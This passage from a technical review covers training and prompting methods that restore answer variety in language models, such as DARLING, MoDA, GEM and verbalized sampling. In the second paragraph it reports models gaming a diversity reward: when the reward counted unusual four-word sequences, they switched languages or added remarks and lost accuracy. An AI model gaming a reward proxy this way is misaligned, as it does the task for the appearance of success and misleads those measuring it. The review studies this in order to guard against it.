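Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from leaving out a step in which GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Leaving out that step alone raised the 8B model's win rate to 52.6%, which accounts for more than half of DARLING's improvement over GRPO. It raised variety only slightly, to 2.3 distinct answers, so most of the gain in variety comes from the diversity reward. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING did slightly worse than GRPO (31% against 34%), though the difference is within the margin of error.

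A diversity reward is another proxy that a policy can exploit. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, models working on maths problems switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was, and their accuracy fell below GRPO's. With the classifier, first-attempt accuracy was higher than GRPO's by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was higher by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

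*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) guards against this kind of hacking with a quality gate. Answers get no reward for being different if their quality falls below a threshold set from the original model's answers to the same prompt. The method, MoDA, also gives the model a numbered role in each system prompt, and training rewards each role for answering differently from the others. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. Its average score on seven general benchmarks rose by 10 points, and was 7 points higher than with DivPO.

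### Separate weights for variety and similarity

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards the policy for spreading its probability, and it penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give each job its own weight and maximise

E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers. When α = β, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. Otherwise, the ideal policy is the ideal ordinary RLHF policy with each answer's probability raised to the power β/α, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

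In the four-joke example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 0.2 gives proportions of 53%, 28%, 14% and 6%. The effective number of jokes rises from 2.1 to 3.1. Unlike MARA, this method leaves the same joke most probable.

Slocum and colleagues derived a DPO-style loss from this objective and trained Mistral-7B with it. They compared their method with ordinary DPO at higher sampling temperatures, pairing each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off on all nine pairs, and on six when DPO could also use three sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. Quality fell as α grew, but most of the text remained readable even at high settings.

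### Stopping SFT before it removes the alternatives

SFT removed most of the variety that OLMo 3's Think models lost, so a fix at that stage could matter more than one during preference training. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute part of SFT's reduction in variety to its cross-entropy loss function. If an example reads "I like coffee", each update on it moves probability from every other word, including "tea", to "coffee", until "coffee" has all of it. Other examples in a large dataset would restore some probability to "tea", but SFT datasets are often too small for that.

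GEM, an alternative to ordinary SFT, starts from two rules. Each update takes probability only from the model's current most likely token, and updates stop once the example's token has become the most likely. The working version is smoother and has a setting, s, between 0 and 1, where s = 1 gives the ordinary SFT loss. By its equations, if the examples follow a distribution p, the ideal GEM model follows p raised to the power s and rescaled. At s = 0.5, a 70–30 split in the data becomes about 60–40. GEM is therefore designed to produce more variety than the data contain. This can offset the narrowness of a small dataset, but it would be a mistake if the goal were to reproduce survey answers in the right proportions.

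In tests on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM produced about the same quality as ordinary SFT. With repeated sampling, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 5 points on chat and 8 on code, and the model often needed only half as many samples to match the version trained with ordinary SFT. GEM also cut the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning by 83%.

### The limits of temperature

Raising the sampling temperature needs no training, and it works well when the answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice questions. Longer answers give the model many chances to pick a bad token. Suppose one token has 99% of the probability and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the nonsensical tokens' combined share rises to 34%. One of Slocum and colleagues' DPO models, sampled at that temperature, began a story about a doctor and drifted into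 scraps of computer code.

Software can limit the damage by discarding tokens whose probability is too low. Min-p sampling, for example, drops any token below a set fraction of the top token's probability. But a plausible token can also be wrong. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths problem in which Llama-3.1-8B has to state the price of a pair of cleats. The model's most likely continuation, 20, leads to the right total, while 30 leads to a wrong one. Sampling can safely vary the wording of such a solution but not its numbers.

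One remedy is a small classifier that predicts where sampling is risky. At those points the software takes the most likely token, and elsewhere it samples at a higher temperature. On three sets of maths problems, this method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than min-p alone. The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. The classifier needs training problems with checkable answers, which limits its use for stories or advice.

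### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the collapse comes from raters' preference for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, the answer that was more likely under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An advantage of one standard deviation in likelihood raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful from 50% to about 59%. In four other preference datasets, some with AI raters, the preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

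The effect may not be pure bias, because familiar wording can also be clearer, and the study matched the answers only on correctness. Either way, it affects variety. If the reward includes a bonus of α · log π_ref(y), the ideal policy becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

where r_true is the reward without the bonus. If four jokes are equally good and α = β, their reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% are squared and rescaled to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, collecting more comparisons doesn't remove such a preference, because a reward model that fits the raters perfectly includes it.

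Zhang and colleagues propose restoring variety with a prompt that asks for five answers, each with a probability, and can specify that every probability should be below 10%. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, and the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different jokes. Asking for probabilities should also bring the list closer to the variety in the pretraining data.

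On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding distance of ordinary prompts. The tests covered large commercial models of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. For poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, variety under an ordinary prompt fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%. So the model could still produce many of the alternatives after DPO, but the prompt didn't recover all the variety lost in SFT.

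People noticed the difference. Thirty annotators for each task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found mixed results from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers within 100 responses when asked for a plain list, and 87% when asked for probabilities too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. Asking for probabilities may help more with open-ended writing than with questions whose answers people could list.

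The annotators judged only variety, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. Quality fell somewhat with the basic prompt, mainly in smaller models, but rose in larger ones when the prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking. The training methods have even less human evidence behind them, since the main results for MARA, DivPO, DARLING and Slocum and colleagues' method all come from automatic judges or reward models. These may favor familiar text, as the raters did, or reward novelty that readers would find pointless.

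In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Without fine-tuning, the smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8%. After fine-tuning, it was 30.6% with questions from ordinary prompts, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Variety produced a measurable benefit here, although generating five answers takes more time and computation than generating one.

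### Different answers for different people

Most of these tests measure only per-input diversity, so a model could pass them while offering every bakery owner the same five names. DARLING's reward has this gap because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. The same stock character could appear in one of the eight stories for every prompt without being counted as repetitive.

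There is little evidence yet that the repairs above restore variety across prompts, which matters for fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes names that recur across a model's stories, such as "Elara" in those from Google's Gemma. It cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Changing the data may work better for such a habit than rewarding differences within a group of answers.

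### Questions with one right answer

Variety doesn't help with simple factual questions, such as when Albert Einstein was born, and it doesn't always help in maths. On the hardest school maths problems, Slocum and colleagues' method beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

Some training repairs are less likely than others to promote wrong answers. DARLING multiplies an answer's reward by its diversity, so a wrong answer that a check scores as zero gains nothing by being unusual. MARA leaves the rewards unchanged when only the right answer passes a fixed threshold. But for tasks without a check, GX-Chen and colleagues count a top percentage of each batch as good. On a factual question, that group could include wrong answers, and MARA would make them as likely as the right one. DivPO also uses a relative threshold, so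 it could choose a rare wrong answer over a common right one.

Prompting avoids this problem because users can ask for one answer or several. Some newer training methods offer the same choice. MoDA gives varied answers only when the prompt assigns a role, and otherwise answers normally. *PRISM* (2026) also trains models to give varied answers on demand, and uses those answers to give reinforcement learning a wider range of maths and code solutions to learn from.
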